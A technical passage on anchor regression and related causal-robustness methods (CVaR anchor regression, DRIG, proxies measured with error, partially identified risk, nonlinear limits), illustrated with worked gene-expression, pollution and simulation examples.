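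Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who proved this quantile result, advise against using it to choose γ when the data are not Gaussian. They predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington from the weather, with the day as the anchor, and looked for the γ that worked best on held-out days. The best γ was about 2 for the 90% quantile of the daily error, where the Gaussian formula gives 2.71, and about 0.35 for the 5% quantile, where the formula gives 0.004.

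Cross-validation is the recommended alternative for choosing γ. The analyst picks a quantile, say 90%, and splits the data so that each anchor level falls entirely into the training part or the test part. For each candidate γ, the analyst fits the predictor on the training part and computes the chosen quantile of the error across the held-out levels. The analyst then averages the results over several splits and selects the γ with the lowest average. This works if future environments differ from the training environments about as much as those differ from one another. Cross-validation can't reveal that a future environment, such as a new hospital, will differ more than that, which is the case a γ well above 1 is meant for.

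Even within that limit, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) reports that selecting γ is difficult. Its cross-validation left out one environment at a time and minimised the average error, whereas anchor regression is designed to minimise the worst-case error. Setting γ from prior knowledge was also difficult, because the best γ depended on how much ordinary regularisation the model used.

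In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) used cross-validation to choose the strength γ for a model of air pollution in five Chinese cities. For each city, they held out each season in turn and used the other three to choose γ between 1 and 41. The chosen value was 1, which gives least squares, in 11 of the 20 cases and 41 in the other 9. Because these values are at the ends of the permitted range, they are hard to interpret as estimates of how much the next season will differ.

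The precision of the estimates can also affect which strength cross-validation selects. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) discusses this for a related estimator with two training environments. When the environments are similar, sampling noise can obscure the differences between them, and cross-validation may favour an intermediate strength, whereas clearer differences may favour a larger one. This tendency would be awkward for anchor regression, because similar environments make the unit small, so a given future shift requires a larger γ.

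### Reading the certificate backwards

The straight line $a+\gamma c$ also answers a question that doesn't require a choice of γ in advance. Suppose a user can tolerate a loss of at most $L$. A given predictor meets this limit for every covered shift up to the strength

$$\gamma_{\text{break}}=\frac{L-a}{c},$$

which we can call its *breaking strength*. Because Theorem 1 is an equality, some shift just beyond this strength does push the loss above $L$. Both $a$ and $c$ come from the training data, so an analyst can compute the breaking strength of any existing linear predictor.

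In the two-gene system, where the batch shifts $X$ by 1 in either direction, the values are as follows.

| Predictor | $a$ | $c$ | Breaking strength, $L=6$ | Breaking strength, $L=4.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 0.44 | 6.25 | 2.88 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 4.02 | 0.08 | 24.25 | 5.88 |
| Causal coefficient | 5.00 | 0 | unlimited | fails with no shift |

With a tolerated loss of 6, least squares stays within the limit for shifts of $X$ up to 2.5 times the usual batch shift, and the γ = 5 predictor does so up to 4.9 times. The causal coefficient cannot meet a limit of 4.5, because its loss is 5 even without a shift.

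A user can also choose the predictor by setting a tolerated loss, which may be easier to name than an expected shift. In this system, the smallest certificate that any coefficient achieves at strength γ is $5-4/(2+\gamma)$, which reaches 4.5 at γ = 6. Anchor regression with γ = 6 achieves this certificate, and no linear predictor can guarantee a loss of at most 4.5 at a higher strength. Someone still has to judge whether a future batch could shift more than about 2.4 times as far as the usual one.

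A high breaking strength applies only to shifts in the directions that the anchors moved. If the hidden gene shifts instead of $X$, the γ = 5 predictor exceeds a loss of 6 at a shift of 0.82, while least squares does so only at 1.25. Scaling up the set does not protect against such a shift, so the set's shape matters as well as its size.

### Rare, large shifts

Anchor regression summarises the training shifts by their average square in each direction, which makes the shift set an ellipsoid. If most batches are ordinary and a few are extreme, the average understates the shifts in the extreme ones. To cover them, the analyst must raise γ, which expands the ellipsoid in every direction. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) proposes a set with a different shape.

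Let environment $e$ make up a share $w_e$ of the training data. Write $\mu_e(b)$ for the mean residual of predictor $b$ in that environment and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ for the variance of the residual. The anchor regression objective is then

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)+\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2.$$

Londschien replaces the second average by a *tail average*, the mean over the worst fraction α of the environments. Its usual name is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For values $z_e$ it equals

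$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(z)=\max\Big\{\sum_e q_e z_e:\ \sum_e q_e=1,\ 0\le q_e\le w_e/\alpha\Big\}.$$

The weights $q_e$ may favour the bad environments, but each weight can be at most $1/\alpha$ times its environment's share of the training data. When $\alpha = 1$, no reweighting is possible and the method is ordinary anchor regression.

Theorem 3 of the paper gives the exact shift set. For every $b$,

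$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b))^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big((P_A(Y-X^\top b))^2\big)=\sup_{v\in C_{\alpha,\gamma}}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big],$$

$$C_{\alpha,\gamma}=\bigcup_{Q}\big\{v:\ vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}_Q[AA^\top]\,M^\top\big\}.$$

The union runs over all distributions $Q$ that reweight the training distribution by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. Each $Q$ contributes the ellipsoid that anchor regression would have used if the environments had occurred in the proportions given by $Q$. The proof is the earlier one with an extra maximum over $Q$. The union contains the anchor ellipsoid of strength $\gamma$ and lies inside the one of strength $\gamma/\alpha$.

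When α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the set has a simple form. Let $\delta_e$ be the shift in environment $e$. Then

$$C_{\alpha,\gamma}=\sqrt{\gamma}\ \mathrm{conv}\{\pm\delta_e\},$$

the convex hull of the training shifts and their mirror images, stretched by $\sqrt\gamma$. With γ = 1 it contains every shift that occurred in training, however rare.

Londschien illustrates this with two predictors and two hidden variables:

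$$X=\delta_e+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=H_1+H_2+\varepsilon_Y.$$

The shift is $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ in 90 percent of the data and $(0,3)$ or $(0,-3)$ in the remaining 10 percent. The average squared shift is $0.9\times1=0.9$ in the first direction and $0.1\times9=0.9$ in the second, so the ellipsoid is a disc, which does not distinguish the two kinds of environment. The disc needs a radius of 3 to include the rare shifts, which requires $0.9\,\gamma\ge9$, or γ of at least 10. It also covers $(3,0)$, a shift three times as large as any that occurred in the first direction. With a tail fraction of α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough to include the rare shifts. The set is then a diamond with corners at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm3)$, and its area is less than a quarter of the disc's.

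The table gives the resulting risks, worked out from the equations. The noise in $Y$ has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones.

| Method | Coefficients | Risk, common | Risk, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Lowest worst-environment risk | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| Anchor regression, equal weights, γ = 2 | 0.33, 0.09 | 3.50 | 2.46 |
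| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

CVaR anchor regression has lower risk than the γ = 10 predictor in both kinds of environment. Choosing a different γ would not help ordinary anchor regression enough, because its risk in the rare environments never falls below 2.69.

A simpler remedy, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues already recommended for very unequal group sizes, is to give every anchor level the same weight in the penalty. In this example, that turns the disc into an ellipse that touches all four training shifts at γ = 2, and the risks are within about 0.05 of those of the CVaR method. It works so well because the example has as many rare environments as common ones. With 18 common environments and two rare ones, equal weights would dilute the rare shifts again, but the tail average would not. New York taxi trips, on which Londschien also tried the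 method, have 261 pickup zones as environments.

### Noisy environments and small ones

GroupDRO, in the second row of the table, minimises the largest risk of any environment. Its solution barely differs from least squares. The common environments have noisier outcomes, which raises their total risk whatever the predictor, so GroupDRO gives the rare environments a weight of 9 percent, slightly less than their actual share. It does best by its own criterion, with a largest risk of 3.21 against 3.45 for CVaR anchor regression. But if the rare shift doubles in size, its risk in those environments rises to 6.6, compared with 3.0 for CVaR anchor regression. The CVaR method reweights only the squared mean residuals and leaves the noise at its training average. If the noise is the same everywhere and γ = 1, its solution also minimises the tail average of the total risks.

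Londschien also shows that anchor regression only needs the noise to be uncorrelated with the anchors, not independent of them, so the noise may be larger in some environments than in others. The certificate then applies to a new environment with average noise. In the example, the CVaR predictor's certificate is 3.35, but its risk in the common environments is 3.45, even though the set contains their shifts, because the noise there has variance 2 rather than the average 1.9. To get a bound for a particular hospital, a user has to add that hospital's noise variance above the average.

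Estimates based on the tail average are less precise because they rely on fewer environments. If the shifts are Gaussian, or more generally *elliptical*, changing α only rescales the ellipsoid, so a larger γ could give the same predictor. Londschien derives a formula for the large-sample variance in one such model. By that formula, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 at γ = 1 raises the variance from 0.56 to 0.87. Much of the increase comes from the larger set, since ordinary anchor regression with γ = 4.4 has the same solution in that model and a variance of 0.86. In simulations of three models with non-elliptical shifts or a nonlinear outcome, smaller values of α gave lower test risks once the sample had 1,000 observations. With smaller samples, they could raise the test risk in one of the three models.

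A further limit affects both versions. The mean residual of an environment with $n_e$ observations contains sampling error, which adds $\sigma_e^2(b)/n_e$ to the expected value of its square. A large γ multiplies this error along with the real shifts. If all environments have the same size $n_e$, working out the expected objective gives an effective strength of

$$\frac{\gamma\,n_e}{n_e+\gamma-1},$$

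which can never exceed $n_e$. With 10 observations per environment, a nominal γ of 10 acts like 5.3, and a nominal γ of 100 like 9.2.

The same error distorts the breaking strength. If the two-gene laboratory has many batches of 50 samples each, the expected estimate of $c$ for the γ = 5 predictor is about 0.16 instead of 0.08. The breaking strength for a loss of 6 is then about 13 instead of 24.25, which errs on the side of caution. For CVaR anchor regression, noise can also affect which environments count as the worst, because small environments can have extreme means by chance. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling error would correct the bias, but the objective would no longer be convex, and an optimiser might get stuck in a local minimum.

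### Shifts in spread as well as in mean

All the sets so far are built from differences between group means. Environments can also differ in spread, as when one laboratory's temperature control is unsteady but correct on average. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) describes a method that uses these differences, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG).

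In their model the shift in environment $e$ is a random vector $\delta^e$ with mean $\mu^e$ and covariance $S^e$. It adds to the equations for $X$ and $Y$, and hidden confounders appear as correlation between the noise terms. One environment, numbered 0, serves as a reference, and its average squared shift must not exceed the average over all environments in any direction. The analyst centres the data at the reference mean. Write $R_e(b)$ for the risk of predictor $b$ in environment $e$, and $\omega^e$ for the weights. DRIG minimises

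$$R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big).$$

At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. By Theorem 2 of the paper, the minimiser has the smallest worst-case risk over the shifts $v$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e\big(S^e-S^0+\mu^e\mu^{e\top}\big).$$

The argument is similar to the earlier proof. The residual is again $w^\top(\varepsilon+\delta^e)$ for a vector $w$ that depends on the predictor, so the risk in each environment is a noise term plus $w^\top(S^e+\mu^e\mu^{e\top})w$. Anchor regression isolates the shifts by taking group means, while DRIG subtracts the reference risk, which cancels the noise term and keeps the differences in spread. If every environment has a fixed shift, the two methods coincide.

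When the shifts are random, anchor regression still works in this model, but its set is

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq\sum_e\omega^e\big(S^e+\gamma\,\mu^e\mu^{e\top}\big),$$

where γ multiplies only the means. If the reference environment has no shift of its own, the bound for DRIG exceeds this one by $(\gamma-1)\sum_e\omega^eS^e$, so DRIG covers at least as much for every γ of 1 or more.

Shen and colleagues give an example with one predictor and a causal coefficient of 2. In the second of two environments, $X$ receives a shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1. At γ = 5, DRIG covers shifts with an average square of up to 3.125, and anchor regression up to 1.125. For a shift at the edge of the larger set, the equations give a risk of 0.94 for DRIG, 0.99 for anchor regression, 1.00 for the causal coefficient and 1.08 for pooled least squares. Raising γ to 21 in anchor regression would make the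 two sets equal, because with one predictor they differ only in size. With several predictors that may be impossible, because the means of two environments differ along a single line and anchor regression can extend its protection only along that line, while the spread can differ in every direction.

DRIG assumes the underlying noise is the same in all environments, so it treats any extra spread as a shift that may grow in deployment. CVaR anchor regression treats extra spread as noise that will stay at its average level. Both models can describe the same training data, and the analyst has to decide which one will hold in deployment.

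Neither anchor regression nor DRIG helps much when the training shift is weak. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) simulated a target with one causal predictor and a second predictor that the target itself influences. The anchor shifted the second predictor by only 0.3 in either direction, or not at all. The average squared shift is therefore 0.06, and a future shift of 1 lies outside the anchor set unless γ is at least 17. Both methods' coefficients stayed far from the causal ones, even with whichever γ in the tested grid performed best on the test data. The paper's own method did better, though its proposers also designed the simulation.

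Shen and colleagues also describe DRIG-A, which replaces the single number γ with a matrix Γ so that the analyst can change the shape of the set. An analyst who expects humidity to vary more than wind speed can choose a Γ that allows larger shifts in humidity. The exact set also depends on the unknown causal effects between the variables, so the analyst can't tell from Γ alone which shifts it covers. For most applications, Shen and colleagues suggest estimating Γ from the new environment, using many cases without outcomes and a few with them. This problem is easier than the original one because the analyst already has some data from the test distribution.

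### Anchors measured with error

A hospital may want protection against changes in its patients' smoking habits but have only their own reports of them. Oberst and colleagues study what happens when the analyst observes a noisy proxy $W$ instead of the anchor $A$. Take a single anchor with variance 1, and let $W=\beta A+\varepsilon_W$ with independent noise. Using $W$ in place of $A$ shrinks the set from $\mathbb{E}[v^2]\le\gamma$ to

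$$\mathbb{E}[v^2]\le1+(\gamma-1)\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_W)},$$

where $v$ is the new value of the anchor and γ is above 1. The *reliability ratio* $\rho$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. If half the variance is noise, a nominal γ of 5 gives an actual strength of 3.

If the analyst knew $\rho$, a larger γ would correct the shrinkage. But the distribution of $X$, $Y$ and $W$ does not generally determine $\rho$, so two causal models can produce identical data and still have different best predictors for the same intended set. The certificate computed from $W$ is correct for some shift set, but the analyst cannot tell how large that set is. An analyst who guesses that $\rho$ is 0.4 when it is 0.2 adds only half the necessary penalty to the bound. With several anchors, the noise may shrink the set more in some directions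 than in others, and then no single γ restores the original shape.

Protection against unlimited shifts is less sensitive to noise in the proxy $W$. If $W$ responds to every direction of the anchor $A$, a residual that $W$ cannot predict is also one that $A$ cannot predict. Protection against bounded shifts, where γ is finite, needs a well-measured anchor.

A second proxy $Z$ solves the problem if its noise is independent of that in $W$. Write $R$ for the residual. With one proxy the penalty involves $\mathbb{E}[RW]^2/\mathbb{E}[W^2]$, and the noise inflates the denominator. Oberst and colleagues use

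$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]\;\mathbb{E}[RZ]}{\mathbb{E}[ZW]}$$

instead. The noise in $W$ is unrelated to both $R$ and $Z$, so it drops out of every factor, and so does the noise in $Z$. What remains equals $\mathbb{E}[RA]^2/\mathbb{E}[A^2]$, the penalty for the true anchor, and the full set returns. With several anchors, each proxy must have as many components as there are anchors and respond to every direction in which they vary. Two questionnaires that patients answer with the same reluctance would not qualify, because their errors are related.

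### Sets with a different centre

All the sets so far contain the training mean and treat a shift and its opposite alike. Sometimes the analyst knows more, for instance that the next season will be warmer. Oberst and colleagues let the analyst specify a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for the future anchor values, and they add an intercept to the predictor. Their estimator minimises the expected loss under a shift with that mean and covariance. It also minimises the worst-case risk over all shifts of the form $\mu+\delta$ with $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\preceq\Sigma$. Ordinary anchor regression is the special case with $\mu=0$ and $\Sigma=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$.

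In the two-gene system, the best coefficient against a shift of $X$ by up to 1.8 in either direction was 1.38, with a risk of 4.24. If the laboratory knows that the shift will be exactly +1.8, the intercept absorbs it, the best coefficient is 2, and the risk falls to 3.00. If the shift then does not occur, this predictor's risk is 6.24, almost twice that of least squares. Oberst and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations.

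The choice of shift set seems to matter less in the pollution data. In the nine cases where cross-validation had chosen a γ above 1, least squares had an average squared error of 0.537, and anchor regression with temperature as the proxy had 0.531. Targeting the set at the mean and variance of the held-out season's temperature, which a real forecaster would have to predict, reduced the error to 0.525.

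## Where the exact guarantee stops: directions not seen in training, and nonlinear models

Raising γ enlarges the anchor regression shift set only along directions in which the training batches already varied. If the next batch also shifts in other directions, the set must be expanded to include them, and the training data may not determine the worst-case risk over this larger set. The proof of Theorem 1 also assumes a linear system and a linear predictor. Without these assumptions, the same formula can give a value far below the true worst-case risk.

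### Three causal models, one set of training data

Add a third measured gene $G$ to the two-gene system. It has unit variance and is unrelated to $X$ and $H$, and no training batch has ever shifted it. In the training data, the target rises by one for every unit of $G$. Perhaps $G$ raises the target directly. Perhaps an unmeasured gene $K$ drives both. Or $G$ lowers the target by one while $K$ raises it by two. All three models have the form

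$$G=K+t,\qquad Y=X+2H+\alpha G+(1-\alpha)K+\varepsilon_Y,$$

with α equal to 1, 0 or −1. The outside shift $t$ is zero throughout training, so $G$ equals $K$ and α cancels. No amount of training data can determine it.

α matters in deployment because a predictor with coefficient $b$ on $G$ adds $(1-b)^2+(\alpha-b)^2t^2$ to the risk. The table gives the total risk when $X$ shifts as far as the γ = 5 set allows and $G$ independently shifts by 2 in either direction.

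| Coefficient on $G$ | $G$ does not shift | α = 1 | α = 0 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anchor regression, any γ) | 4.43 | 4.43 | 8.43 | 20.43 |
| 0 | 5.43 | 9.43 | 5.43 | 9.43 |

Anchor regression's certificate of 4.43 holds if $G$ does not change or if $G$ causes the target. Otherwise its risk can be more than four times as high, and nothing in the training data would indicate this. Kostin and colleagues call the robust risk *partially identified* in this situation because the data narrow it to a set of possible values rather than a single one.

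### The best guarantee that remains

Their model has $X_e=A_e+\eta$ and $Y_e=\beta^\top X_e+\xi$ in environment $e$. The causal coefficients $\beta$ and the distribution of the noise $(\eta,\xi)$ are the same in every environment. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders. One reference environment has no shift. The shifts $A_e$ act only on the predictors, whereas anchor regression also permits shifts of the target and of hidden variables.

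Let $\mathcal S$ be the span of the training shifts. Comparing the average of $X_eY_e$ in a shifted environment with its average in the reference environment identifies $\beta^{\mathcal S}$, the component of β in $\mathcal S$. The data do not determine the rest of β, because a different correlation between η and ξ can offset any change in that part, as $K$ does for $G$.

Suppose the deployment shift satisfies

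$$\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\preceq\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\gamma' RR^\top,$$

where $M_{\text{seen}}$ covers directions in $\mathcal S$, and the columns of $R$ are orthonormal directions perpendicular to $\mathcal S$. The *worst-case robust risk* of a predictor is its largest risk over all these shifts and over all models that fit the training distributions. Without a further assumption it can be infinite, since the unknown part of β could be arbitrarily large. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that β has length at most $C$, which limits its unknown part to $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|^2}$. Their Theorem 3.1 then gives

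$$\mathfrak R(b)=R_0(b)+\gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S}-b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S}-b)+\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top b\|\big)^2,$$

where $R_0(b)$ is the risk in the reference environment. The first two terms are the familiar robust risk for shifts in known directions. In the new directions, a shift enters the residual in proportion to the gap between the true coefficients and $b$. The gap is largest if the unknown part of β has its full length and points away from $R^\top b$, hence the sum inside the last square. In the gene example, $C=\sqrt2$ allows any α between −1 and 1, and $\gamma'=4$ reproduces the largest entries of the table, 20.43 and 9.43.

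Multiplied out, the last term is a constant plus $2\gamma'C_{\ker}\|R^\top b\|+\gamma'\|R^\top b\|^2$. This is an ordinary shrinkage penalty, except that it applies only to directions that no environment has moved. The unsquared norm can push the coefficients there to exactly zero. Kostin and colleagues prove that this happens once $\gamma'$ exceeds a threshold, and the smallest worst-case robust risk that any linear predictor can achieve is then

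$$\gamma'C_{\ker}^2+\min_{R^\top b=0}\big[R_0(b)+\gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S}-b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S}-b)\big].$$

Below the threshold, the same expression with an unrestricted minimum is a lower bound. For the three genes, the best coefficient on $G$ is $(1-\gamma')/(1+\gamma')$ when $\gamma'$ is below 1 and zero otherwise. For a shift of half a unit ($\gamma'=0.25$), this coefficient is 0.6 and gives a guarantee of 5.23, compared with 5.43 for the best guarantee from anchor regression.

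Anchor regression is thus nearly optimal for tiny shifts in new directions, but gets further from optimal as they grow. In the example, its worst-case risk rises by 4 for each unit of $\gamma'$, while the best predictor's rises by 1 beyond the threshold. Ordinary least squares has the same problem. In general, the excess slope disappears only if the training shifts already span every direction or if the new directions carry no confounding that affects the predictor.

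The analyst must now choose $\gamma'$ and $C$, which the training data do not determine, so this result brings back the difficulty that causal sets were supposed to ease. Unlabelled cases from the deployment site can help with $\gamma'$, since the second moments of $X$ there bound the shift, but they do not identify causal coefficients. These choices affect the guaranteed risk more than they affect the predictor. In the gene example, raising $C_{\ker}$ from 1 to 2 leaves the best coefficient at $\gamma'=4$ at zero but increases the guaranteed risk from 9.43 to 21.43.

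### Simulations and gene knockdowns

In a simulation with 15 predictors, Kostin and colleagues used one reference environment and six shifted ones, so training covered six directions. They chose the causal coefficients in the other nine to be as unfavourable as the training data allowed. When the test shifts stayed within the six known directions, the risk of both robust methods, anchor regression and the new estimator, levelled off as γ rose, while that of least squares kept growing. They then fixed γ at 40 and added shifts in two new directions, with $\gamma'$ between 0 and 2. Every method's error grew linearly with $\gamma'$, but much faster for anchor regression and least squares than for the new estimator, which stayed close to the theoretical bound.

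The real data come from single cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. Each of 28 genes served as the target in turn, with its three most strongly correlated genes as predictors. The training data combined 10,691 untreated cells with just 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. A different predictor gene was suppressed in 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of the test cells.

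With no new directions in the test data, anchor regression and DRIG did best. Once a third of the cells came from a new direction, both did worse than least squares, and their gap to the worst-case robust predictor widened as that share grew. Twenty cells give an imprecise estimate of a shift, and Kostin and colleagues fixed γ at 50 for both methods. But imprecision alone can't explain the reversal, because the same fitted models did best when the test data had no new directions. The experiment fixed $C_{\ker}$ at 1 for the new method and did not test how an analyst would choose that value.

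The most direct remedy is to collect data that vary in the missing direction. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the most unfavourable model compatible with the data to decide which gene to perturb next. They also mention a related approach that starts from a known causal graph, which can rule out some of the compatible models before any new experiment.

### Too few anchors, and weak ones

Counting equations shows when the data leave coefficients open. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* compares two environments and looks for coefficients that solve

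$$\big(\mathbb{E}_1[XX^\top]-\mathbb{E}_2[XX^\top]\big)\,b=\mathbb{E}_1[XY]-\mathbb{E}_2[XY].$$

If the matrix on the left is invertible, there is one solution. If the environments differ in only some of the predictors, the matrix is typically singular, and there are infinitely many solutions or none. Suppose one batch is unshifted and the other shifts only gene $X$, by one unit. The equation then fixes the coefficient on $X$ at 1 but does not determine the coefficient on $G$. If the second batch shifted both genes by one unit, the data would fix only the sum of the two coefficients. One anchor contrast gives only one restriction on the coefficients, and measuring more cells does not add another.

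A bounded guarantee still holds when a direction is missing from training. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* defines its penalty so that every solution of the equation gives the same penalty value. The worst-case formula stays exact because the corresponding shift set allows no extra movement in the missing direction. However, the limiting coefficients can no longer be interpreted causally.

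An anchor can also point in the right direction but be too weak to use. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* simulates this case with an anchor effect of 0.3. The correct coefficients are 2 for the causal predictor and 0 for the second predictor, which is caused by the target. The table shows averages over 100 replications.

| Method | Worst test error | Distance from causal coefficients |
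|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| The paper's penalty, without the anchor | 4.22 | 0.053 |
| The paper's penalty, within each anchor level | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| Causal coefficients | 4.01 | 0 |

With unlimited data, anchor regression would reach the causal coefficients as γ grows, because only a zero coefficient on the second predictor removes the anchor from the residual. But it gets there slowly. Worked out from the equations, its distance from them is about

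$$\frac{5.67}{6.53+0.12\,\gamma},$$

so γ would have to be about 1,300 to bring the distance down to 0.035. The anchor shifts the second predictor by 0.3 against a standard deviation of about 2.1, and a γ of that size would magnify every sampling error in the group means. If the group with no shift serves as DRIG's reference, DRIG has the same solution as anchor regression in an infinite sample. Its much larger error must then come from the finite sample or from the tuning grid.

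The comparison tunes every method on the test shifts, so all these figures reflect ideal tuning. Those shifts either reverse the target's effect on the second predictor, or double it and triple the noise. Reversing the effect changes the matrix $B$, which is fixed in the anchor theorem, so the large errors do not contradict the theorem. They show that a weak anchor offers little protection against shifts outside the theorem.

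The same paper measured how much it helps to train on more environments. It predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, training on untreated cells plus cells from up to ten knockdown experiments. The test data came from the 50 knockdowns of other genes on which least squares, fitted to the untreated cells, did worst. The table gives the worst mean squared error across the 50, again with ideal tuning.

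| Knockdowns in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | The paper's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 |

One knockdown was of little use to anchor regression. With five, DRIG overtook the new penalty, which hardly benefited from additional knockdowns.

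The new penalty relies on an assumption about noise instead of differences between environments. If the noise in the target's equation is independent of the causal prediction, the causal function has the same mean squared error at every predicted value. The penalty increases with how much a function's mean squared error varies across predicted values. Other functions can also have constant error, and the further condition that rules them out can't be tested from a single distribution. If the predictors and the target are jointly Gaussian, least squares has constant error too, so the penalty doesn't distinguish it from the causal function.

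### When the system is not linear

Suppose a batch label $A=\pm1$ shifts a single predictor, and the target depends on its square:

$$X=A+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X^2+\varepsilon_Y,$$

with standard normal noise. The batches move the only predictor there is, so no direction is missing. Anchor regression with an intercept predicts the constant 2 at every γ. Both batches have a mean target of 2, so the residual has no batch component, and the objective is 7 whatever γ is. In a linear system that would certify a risk of at most 7 under shifts of any size. But if a new batch shifts $X$ by 3, which γ = 9 supposedly covers, the mean of $Y$ is 10 and the predictor's risk is 103.

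The mean residual is no longer proportional to the shift. Opposite training shifts changed it by the same amount, which the intercept absorbed, but a larger shift changes it by a different amount, which the intercept does not absorb. A more flexible predictor would learn the squared term from these data, though that solves the problem only where the training data include enough values of $X$.

Christiansen and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for a nonlinear predictor to generalise to interventions, as well as impossibility results. To see the basic obstacle, suppose $X$ never exceeds 2 in training. Two causal functions that agree up to 2 but differ by $c$ at 3 then produce identical training distributions. If an intervention sets $X$ to 3, any predictor is wrong by at least $c/2$ under one of them, so its expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by at least $c^2/4$. Since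 $c$ can be arbitrarily large, no predictor has a finite worst-case risk over all the functions that fit the training distribution. This is the nonlinear counterpart of the unknown coefficient on $G$, and more data from the same range do not help.

A guarantee outside the training range therefore requires a restriction on the function class. Christiansen and colleagues use differentiable functions that continue as straight lines beyond the range of the training data, so the value and slope at the edge determine the function outside it. For this class they propose NILE, which estimates the causal function with a nonlinear version of instrumental variables and extends it linearly. Its guarantee depends on the function being linear outside the training range, which the training data can't test.

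Bounding the function's second derivative is a weaker restriction and gives a weaker guarantee. If the second derivative is at most $L$ in absolute value, two functions with the same value and slope at the edge of the training range can differ by $Ld^2$ at a distance $d$ beyond it. No prediction there can guarantee an excess squared error below $(Ld^2/2)^2$, which grows 16-fold when the distance doubles. $L$ plays the role that $C$ played for the coefficients. Gaussian predictors have an unlimited range in theory, but any real sample covers a finite range, so the same problem arises in practice.

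### Several targets, and ordered or censored outcomes

The theorem still holds for some extensions, such as a linear model that predicts several targets and is scored by the sum of their squared errors. Each residual is still linear in the shift, so for random shifts whose second moments obey the bound $\gamma M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top$, the sum of the single-target anchor objectives equals the worst-case total risk exactly. For fixed shifts, the sum is only an upper bound, because one fixed shift usually cannot be the worst for every target at once. The same reasoning applies to other multivariate methods if their loss is a weighted sum of second moments of linear residuals.

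Squared error does not suit many outcomes. A doctor may grade pain as mild, moderate or severe, or a study may end before some patients relapse, leaving only a minimum time to relapse for them. *Distributional anchor regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022) extends the method to such ordered and censored outcomes. It models the whole conditional distribution of $Y$ and replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood. The penalty applies to the part of a generalised residual that the anchors predict. This residual is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to an added intercept.

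For a normal outcome with variance 1, this residual is the ordinary one. A penalty weight of τ then gives half the anchor regression objective with $\gamma=1+2\tau$, apart from a constant, so the theorem applies. For a graded or censored outcome, the proof fails because the loss is not quadratic in the shift. For example, suppose a binary outcome occurs half the time, and a logistic predictor's score should be 0 but moves with the shift. A shift of 1 in the score adds 0.12 to the expected log loss. A shift of 4 adds 1.33, about 11 times as much, whereas a quadratic loss would add 16 times as much. A multiple of the training penalty therefore does not equal the loss added by a larger shift. The training objective can still be used for these outcomes, but its value does not guarantee a limit on the loss under shifts.

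### Trees and neural networks

The intensive-care study that found it hard to select γ also introduced anchor boosting, which builds an ensemble of decision trees with the anchor penalty in its training loss. The theorem does not hold for trees, even in a linear system. A tree's prediction is constant beyond its outermost split, so an ensemble can fit every training batch well and leave hardly any batch component in the residual, yet have a squared error that grows with the square of $X$'s distance from the training range. The tests on patient data examine whether the penalty still helps on new hospitals.

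One can minimise the DRIG objective over neural networks as easily as over linear predictors. According to *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, training this way is still well defined, but the objective equals a worst-case risk only for linear predictors in a linear structural model. In that setting, stronger noise in an environment never lowers the risk of any linear predictor. A nonlinear predictor can have a lower risk in the noisier environment, so the difference between the two risks no longer measures how much a stronger shift would increase the risk.

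An exact theorem can still hold if the shift set is changed. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* bounds the second moments of $X$ and $Y$ directly, by the average over the two training environments plus γ/2 times a matrix built from their difference. The worst-case formula then requires only finite second moments and a predictor that is linear in its coefficients. The system may be nonlinear and need not be causal, and the predictor may use transformed features such as splines.

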